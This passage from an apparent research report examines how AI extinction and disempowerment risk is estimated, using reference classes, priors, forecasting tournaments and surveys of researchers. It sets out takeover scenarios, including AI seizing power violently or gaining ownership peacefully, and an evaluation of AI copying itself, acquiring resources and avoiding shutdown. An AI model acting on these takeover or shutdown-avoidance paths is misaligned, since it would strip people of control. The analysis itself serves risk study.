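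He told a reader that the control figures estimate how much of the future's value will depend on what AI systems do, though people could still be directing those systems. He guessed that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future. This guess comes closer to measuring permanent disempowerment than either headline figure does, but it is not a historical rate. He expects the risk of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to fall between his ranges for extinction and control.

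### Estimating a rate from zero cases

No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the simple base rate is 0/n, or zero. Few people would conclude that the next invention can't. The usual solution is to begin with a prior, a set of beliefs about the rate before seeing any cases, and then update it. Freitas-Groff uses one called the Beta(0.5, 0.5) or Jeffreys prior, which allows any rate between 0% and 100% but gives extra weight to rates near either end. After n cases, k of which had the outcome, the expected rate is

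(k + 0.5) ÷ (n + 1)

He went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine causing extinction. His results imply about ten distinct categories. None of them caused extinction, so the estimate is 0.5 ÷ 11, or 4.5%. Counting each invention separately gave about 90 and lowered the estimate to 0.5%. The estimates differ because a nuclear bomb and a later, better nuclear bomb can count as one trial or two.

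The prior also affects the estimate. The calculations earlier in this report, such as the one for steam power, electricity and computers, started with every rate equally likely, which gives the formula (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

| Cases without an extinction | Jeffreys prior | All rates equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 8.3% |
| 90 | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Both estimates fall as safe cases accumulate, but the second stays almost twice as high as the first no matter how many there are. When the outcome has never happened, we can't tell from evidence alone which estimate is right.

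Ten safe cases are also consistent with a much higher rate. If each category of invention had a 37% chance of causing extinction, humanity would still survive all ten about 1% of the time. Freitas-Groff thinks his figures for past inventions should perhaps be an upper bound, because they start from a 50% chance of extinction and don't account for the hundreds of thousands of years humans have survived.

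### What survivors can't observe

Humans could not have recorded their own extinction, so a count of past human extinctions will always be zero, however dangerous the past was. *Anthropic shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) gave this problem its name.

Suppose 1,000 civilizations each invent ten technologies, and each technology has a 20% chance of destroying its inventors. About 107 civilizations will survive all ten. Historians in each will find no extinctions in ten trials, and the Jeffreys formula will give them an estimated risk of 4.5% per technology, far below the true 20%.

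But a record without catastrophe is still evidence that the risk is low. If the chance were 1% per technology, about 904 of the 1,000 civilizations would survive. A historian who thought both chances equally likely, and who could be in any surviving civilization, would be more than eight times as likely to be in one that faced the 1% chance as in one that faced the higher chance. Whether survivors should reason this way is disputed. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the impossibility of observing one's own extinction does not bias the historical record.

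Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, measured how large the bias could be for natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. If the yearly risk μ is constant, the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt)

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If the risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably below that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000.

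They then modelled the selection effect by assuming that humans had to reach some further stage, such as language or science, before they could study their own past. If humans reach this stage through a single chance event, the limits on yearly risk rise by less than a factor of two, however rare the event is. This is because the few survivors in a very dangerous world would have had to reach the stage quickly. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, they would look back on a history of about 1,000 years, not 200,000.

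The bias becomes severe only if the stage takes a nearly fixed time. If nobody could do science until 200,000 years had passed, every scientist would see a record at least that long however high the risk was, so nobody could use its length to estimate the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a nearly fixed time implausible because chance affects almost every biological and cultural process.

None of these limits applies to AI. They cover only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk over the past few hundred thousand years, and our ancestors faced neither nuclear weapons nor AI. But a low natural risk means that if the total risk of extinction this century is as high as 1%, nearly all of it must come from dangers people created.

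### Counting deaths instead of extinctions

Choosing an outcome that has happened before avoids the problem of having no past cases to count. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compiled a list of past wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and systems of forced labour, and counted those that killed a given share of the world's population within a decade.

Eleven events since 1500 killed at least 1% of the population, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed at least 10%, the rate is 0.2% a year. Over fifty years, these rates imply a 64% chance of at least one event at the 1% threshold and a 10% chance at the 10% threshold. People could therefore use the same data to argue that catastrophe this century is likely or unlikely, depending on which threshold they choose.

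In this range, an event with ten times the death rate is about a tenth as common. Extending the pattern to events that kill everyone would give extinction a probability of 0.02% a year, or once every 5,000 years on average. Humans have existed for at least forty times that long, so either the pattern stops holding below a 100% death rate or the danger is far greater now than it used to be. Steinhardt's counts are therefore poor evidence about extinction, though they are good evidence about very large disasters.

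The rate of recorded disasters jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, and Steinhardt suspects that this reflects better records. He also wonders whether years are the right unit, because the world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did in the previous nineteen centuries. If disasters depend on economic growth, a count by calendar year could understate the current rate, but he sees no sign in his data that the rate has risen with growth.

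All eleven events were wars, famines or epidemics. He examines what made them so deadly and finds that the causes of great disasters either start out very large or can spread, by copying themselves or by coordinating. AI systems can copy themselves and learn to coordinate. From his counts, he estimates a 5% chance over 25 years of an event that kills 10% of people. He expects AI to add another 10 percentage points, based on his own judgement of how closely it resembles the historical cases.

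### Whether AI has a usable reference class

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of this kind are not worth calculating, because human extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class. They accept that the usefulness of a reference class is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. An insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, but that is still accurate enough to set a price. Political events such as a country leaving the euro are harder to classify, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI much harder still.

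In their view, the main uncertainties are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it, and extinct animals and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about either. They contrast this with asteroids. Astronomers have never seen a civilization-ending impact, but they have observed thousands of small ones and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate. Nobody has a comparable theory connecting small AI accidents to human extinction.

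This is a strong objection to treating 4% like an insurer's figure, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. If a reference class is too unlike AI to support an estimate of 4%, it can't support one of 0.01% either. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would help across a range of possible levels of risk, including a negligible one.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, explains why the outside view works well in other areas. A student who planned to finish three essays about ten days early, but finished each a day or two before the deadline, will probably finish the fourth just as close to the deadline. He compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel after drawing many similar ones, because the new case resembles the past cases as closely as they resemble each other.

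AI has no clear set of similar past cases. Yudkowsky describes one commenter who classed predictions of transformative AI with other beliefs that a new world is coming, and who said such beliefs had come true 0% of the time. The economist Robin Hanson instead used the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each brought much faster growth, and from them Hanson projected an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky would choose the origin of life and the start of human design, but he would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions. He points out that somebody will be able to name a class that fits whatever happens.

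Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the argument, and that inside and outside views differ only in degree. He suggested comparing how well the concepts each side relies on, including "intelligence" and "self-improving", had worked in the past. This is sensible, but these concepts have little track record for AI more capable than humans.

Freitas-Groff replies to these criticisms that reference classes should start a discussion, and that people should then adjust for other arguments. He adds that the many possible classes are not equally plausible. He also says that arguments about AI often rely on general claims that can be tested against history. For example, if any intelligent being tends to seek resources, then intelligent animals should do so too.

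*Taboo “Outside View”* raises a problem that these answers don't fully solve. It warns that people often use the good reputation of reference-class forecasting to justify looser methods, including taking a weighted sum of many estimates with weights chosen by intuition. Forecasting tournaments have not shown that such weighted sums work. Freitas-Groff's overall averages depend on weights of this kind, so the evidence that good forecasters start from base rates gives them only limited support.

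### Choosing the outcome after seeing the cases

In the comments on his post, Yudkowsky adds that people often search for a reference class that supports a conclusion they have already reached. They can choose an outcome the same way. Six classes and four outcomes give up to 24 rates, and a person who has seen them all can report whichever suits their argument.

Product defects show how much room there is within a single class. Freitas-Groff gives three figures for American cars, each of which could stand for the chance that AI goes badly wrong:

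| Outcome counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| The car is under a recall notice | 25% |
| The car is under a recall notice that involves a risk of death | 3.7% |
| A defect kills the owner | about 1 in 27 million |

The last figure depends on his assumption that a dangerous recall means a one-in-a-million chance of death. He doubts that car defects reveal much about AI, but he still includes them in his average.

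His choice about governments and companies mattered more. He considered adding a projection that 90% of minority languages will disappear, and the decline of self-employment in the United States from nearly everyone before the Industrial Revolution to about 10%. He left both out because they mostly reflect absorption into a larger group rather than anything like extinction. Counting a lost language as an extinction would have given this class a rate of 90%, higher than any extinction rate he used.

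Leaving them out was reasonable, and it matches his treatment of human relatives that merged with *Homo sapiens*. But someone who regards the loss of a language as the end of a people could object, and he made the choice knowing the numbers. Researchers in other fields usually guard against this by writing down the outcome, the unit and the time limit before collecting data. That is hard here because most people who study AI risk already know roughly what happened to the mammoth and the horse.

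The next best protection is to publish every rate, including the unconvincing ones, as Freitas-Groff largely does. Readers can then see which cases a conclusion depends on. He finds that large mammals are the only class with an extinction rate in the middle or upper double digits, so anyone who uses history to argue that extinction is more likely than not has to rely almost entirely on large mammals.

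## What forecasters say when asked about different outcomes

Instead of counting past cases, researchers can ask people how likely they think each outcome is. Two surveys about different outcomes usually question different people, so a gap between their results could come from the outcomes or from the people. The effect of how the outcome is defined is easier to see when the same people judge several outcomes.

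### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. Superforecasters and specialists in AI and other dangers estimated threats to humanity up to 2100, with incentives to share arguments that might persuade each other. They estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of all people within five years, and separately the chance that it would cause extinction. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the median answers:

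| Group | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | AI causes extinction | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 |

Risk estimates are four to six times as high for the milder outcome as for extinction, and six to eight times as high among experts as among superforecasters. The choice of forecasters therefore affects the estimate slightly more than the choice between these two outcomes.

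An AI disaster that killed everyone would almost always kill at least 10% of people within some five-year period. The table can therefore be used to roughly estimate the chance that an AI disaster killing at least 10% of people would end in extinction. The experts' medians imply 25%, and the superforecasters' medians imply 18%. The two groups disagreed much more about how likely AI was to cause a disaster on this scale than about how likely such a disaster was to kill everyone.

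These rates are approximate because the median answer to each question can come from a different person, and the medians themselves are uncertain. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.49% to 10% for the experts' extinction figure.

### Twenty-two people over eight weeks

Neither group persuaded the other much, so the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. It recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant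 had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarize each other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below 1 million, for at least a million years. Over the eight weeks, the concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

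Participants also judged other outcomes. The wider set of harms in this table covers extinction, the loss of more than half the population, and very low well-being.

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Wider set of harms by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
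| Wider set of harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

The bottom row counts a broader set of outcomes than the top row and also allows about 900 more years, so the broader definition alone doesn't explain why the two groups seem close to agreement there. The row for the wider set by 2100 separates the two changes. Broadening the outcome while keeping the 2100 deadline cuts the ratio between the groups' forecasts from 167 to 4.6, but it widens the gap between them from 19.9 to 27.4 percentage points. Extending the deadline then reduces both.

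The definition brought the groups closer only if we measure disagreement as a ratio. In percentage points, all of the convergence came from the longer horizon. Percentage points are more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention, because expected deaths rise in proportion to the probability.

The ratio of 167 also partly reflects how the researchers chose participants. They picked sceptics who had put the probability of extinction by 2100 below 1%, and concerned participants whom they expected to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. People chosen for opposite views on one question will usually be closer on others, even if how the outcome is defined has no effect.

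### What each group expected to go wrong

A survey during the project split the wider set into six outcomes that could not overlap. These are the median probabilities for each by 2100:

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without anyone intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
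| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people use AI to do harm | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |

The concerned group's medians for the separate outcomes total 23.5%, well short of its 35% median for the whole set, because medians don't have to add up. Still, the two groups were clearly worried about different futures, and would have been even if their overall figures had matched. Extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's total and less than 1% of the sceptics', while very low well-being makes up 13% and 86%. The sceptics also thought very low well-being was more likely than the concerned group did.

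Well-being counts as very low if the median country in the World Happiness Report scores below 4. The report ranks countries by how their people rate their own lives on a scale from 0 to 10. In 2020–2022 the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

This is a demanding definition of welfare loss. A fall from 5.7 to 4.1 would not count, even though it would make billions of people less satisfied with their lives. The test uses the middle country, so Iceland counts as much as India. It also doesn't compare people's lives with how they would have lived without AI.

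For the 1,000-year question, Rosenberg and colleagues split the answers by period but not by outcome:

| When one of the harms happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Never in the 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group expected the danger to come early and then mostly pass, while the sceptics expected most of it after 2100. These answers don't show whether the sceptics expected the later harms to be mostly extinction or mostly misery.

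None of the six harms is permanent disempowerment, so an AI takeover that left everyone living comfortably would not count. The closest question was when AI would become the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, though three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

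Rosenberg and colleagues took an answer of "never" to mean that the participant thought the event less than 50% likely. If we read the dates the same way, the typical concerned participant thought AI would probably overtake humans by 2045, but put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. Anyone who considers that loss of power a catastrophe in itself would get a risk above 50% from the same group's answers. Some participants said they would not necessarily see the loss of power as bad.

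### Extinct species and slow change

The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals that died out as humans spread. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly and that new technology takes longer to spread than its inventors expect. One sceptic also listed earlier warnings that had come to little, including the population bomb and the millennium bug.

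Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. But sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would end a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary to claim that humans would go on living safely beside something smarter than themselves.

One sceptic pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their kitchens, but no society has ever tried to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, and asked why a powerful AI would go to such trouble over humans. This is a fair argument against deliberate extermination, but a weaker answer to the worry that AI would use up what people need to live. It doesn't address loss of control, since cockroaches have no control over what people do.

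One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species was less bleak than they had thought. Published rates for those species range from about 6% to 100%, depending on whether species that disappeared for other reasons count. Someone who counted every disappearance could have raised their forecast after studying the same fossils. None of the other 21 participants gave a historical extinction rate as a reason for changing their mind.

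Some concerned participants doubted that reference classes could settle much about AI, though one added that because many different classes are possible, people should be wary of starting from a probability very close to 0% or 100%.

Another concerned participant noticed that the groups also multiplied the probabilities of different events. Sceptics tended to list the steps that had to go wrong for humans to die out, while the concerned group listed the steps that had to go right for humans to survive. With four steps that each have a 50% chance, the sceptics' method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the concerned group's method gives 94%. A historical rate could help forecasters choose between these starting points, but only if both sides accepted the reference class.

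### Greenblatt's objection to the definition

Greenblatt objected that the study's definition of existential catastrophe covers only about a quarter of the catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He thinks that after a typical takeover the economy would grow enormously and whoever was in charge would keep some humans around. The takeover would then not count under the study's definition, because the economy would stay above $1 trillion and the population above 1 million.

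In one of his scenarios, AI systems seize power violently and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. They leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, enough to support a very large population. In another, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully and eventually own nearly everything without killing anyone. He counts both as existential catastrophes because humans permanently lose most of what the future could have offered them, but he accepts that people might disagree about how bad the peaceful version is.

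Multiplying the concerned group's 20% by four to correct for this would be a mistake. As Greenblatt noticed, their 32% chance that more than 60% of people die suggests that they put a higher probability on AI killing most people than he does. The sceptics may have been closer to his view, but multiplying their 0.12% by four still gives less than 0.5%. His objection changes what the forecasts are about but doesn't explain why the groups disagree.

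The definition changed some individual forecasts. The most pessimistic participant went from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers that humans survive. This participant put the chance of such a takeover at about 10%, which could account for the fall without any drop in the overall chance of takeover.

One sceptic raised their forecast after realizing that a collapse beginning this century would count even if the last people died much later. They then lowered it from 0.3% to 0.2% after working out that an economy below $1 trillion implied the deaths of at least 85% of people.

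The researchers replied that they had wanted a broader definition, closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes a permanent dystopia. They could not find a satisfactory way to decide whether such a dystopia had happened, and their concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. Apollo Research left disempowerment out of its cost estimates for a similar reason.

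Greenblatt suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. That is easier to judge than whether humanity has lost its potential, and by the same test all seven other great ape species have lost control of their future. But a government with nuclear weapons can already kill most of its citizens, so the test would also need to specify that people cannot remove those in charge.

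### How AI researchers answered different wordings

Grace and colleagues studied question wording with a much larger group. In October 2023 they surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and they published the results in a journal in 2025. Every respondent considered a future in which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent then answered one of three more specific questions, assigned at random.

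| Outcome | Share of respondents who gave it at least a 10% chance |
|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run result, such as extinction | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 51% |
| AI causes extinction or such disempowerment within 100 years | 41% |

The median answer was 5% for the general question and either 5% or 10% for the others, so the wording mattered much less than it did in the 2023 collaboration. But some of the differences are illogical. The share of people answering at least 10% rose from 47% to 51% when the question specified a failure to control AI. That is only one way AI could cause extinction, so adding it should, if anything, lower the probability. With groups of 1,321 and 661 people, the rise could be due to chance.

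The gap between 38% and 47% is harder to dismiss. "Extremely bad" includes extinction, and the general question also assumed that very capable machines would exist, so its answers should have been at least as high. People may have given lower figures because they also had to assign probabilities to four other outcomes. If so, a question's format can affect the answer as much as the outcome being asked about.

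All three specific questions ask for the probability of extinction or disempowerment, without separating the two. A researcher who sees a 10% chance that AI will rule over a comfortable humanity and one who sees a 10% chance that it will kill everyone could both answer 10%. The survey therefore can't show which of these outcomes AI researchers consider more likely.

"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" does show a large effect of wording on a different outcome, people losing their economic role. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so these dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates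 are 69 years apart. One possible reason is that people answering about occupations first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

### One person's list, and surveys from 2026

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, tired of giving one number for several different questions. In 2023 he published a list of probabilities for different outcomes:

| Outcome | Christiano's probability |
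|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Most people die within that time because of an AI takeover | 11% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

By "powerful AI" he meant AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete. He put takeover at 22% and most people dying at 20%, but these are different events. He thought many takeovers would leave most people alive, and takeover accounts for only 11 percentage points of the 20%, with other causes making up the rest. His figure for humanity ruining its future is higher, at 46%, because he thought this could happen in many ways besides takeover. A journalist could truthfully report his estimate of disaster as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which outcome they counted.

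He warned readers not to take the figures too seriously. He said he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without learning anything new. That range is wider than the gap between 22% and 46%, so a change in one of his published numbers may be only day-to-day variation.

Surveys still combine outcomes that he separated. In February 2026, the organizers of a summit for people who work on existential risk asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median of 59 answers was 25%, but the comments show that respondents had different outcomes in mind. One put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The respondents were also a selected group, since people who think the risk is tiny rarely make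 a career of working on it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026 about several harms separately, including financial losses from cybercrime and the chance that one of the ten largest economies would slide into authoritarianism. For many questions, respondents also gave forecasts under specific scenarios of AI progress, which helps estimate how much risk rapid progress adds. The institute's survey of economists, discussed earlier, used the same method for jobs and growth.

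Authoritarian backsliding is closer to loss of power than a death toll is, and researchers can check for it within a few years. But it differs from humans losing control to AI, because a dictatorship leaves some humans in charge and may fall.

### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

None of these forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 can be checked yet, and if humans go extinct, nobody will be able to check the extinction forecasts. Good forecasters built their track records on questions about the much nearer future. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one study of forecasts over 25 years, in which experts beat simple extrapolation on some kinds of question but did much worse than they had over short periods.

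The same people also made shorter-term forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, so both forecasts were too late, the superforecasters' by ten years. This counts against assuming that AI will progress slowly. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because both groups in the 2023 collaboration already thought AI was about 90% likely to surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and they disagreed about what would happen next.

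The 2023 participants looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring their views closer together. The best one was whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant.

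Participants disagreed about how a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15% would affect the risk of existential catastrophe. Ten thought such growth would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Some thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI.

The answers also depended on how long people thought. Participants considered what they would believe if AI caused two large disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes, the concerned group treated this as one of the strongest signs of danger. When they spent about an hour on a version of the question, the median participant said the disasters would lower their estimate of existential catastrophe. Individual answers to the longer version ranged from 6% to 90%.

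Forecasts like these are still useful for finding out what people mean. If someone gives 30% for takeover and 3% for extinction, they expect most takeovers to leave survivors, even if both numbers are badly wrong. Asking about more than one outcome also exposes contradictions, such as a higher probability for extinction by AI than for all extremely bad outcomes combined.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability can hide how little anyone knows about AI risk. If a die has a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. Reporting both numbers shows how much depends on the unseen sides. Forecasters could do the same for each outcome, with a low figure for what the evidence supports and a high figure for what they can't rule out.
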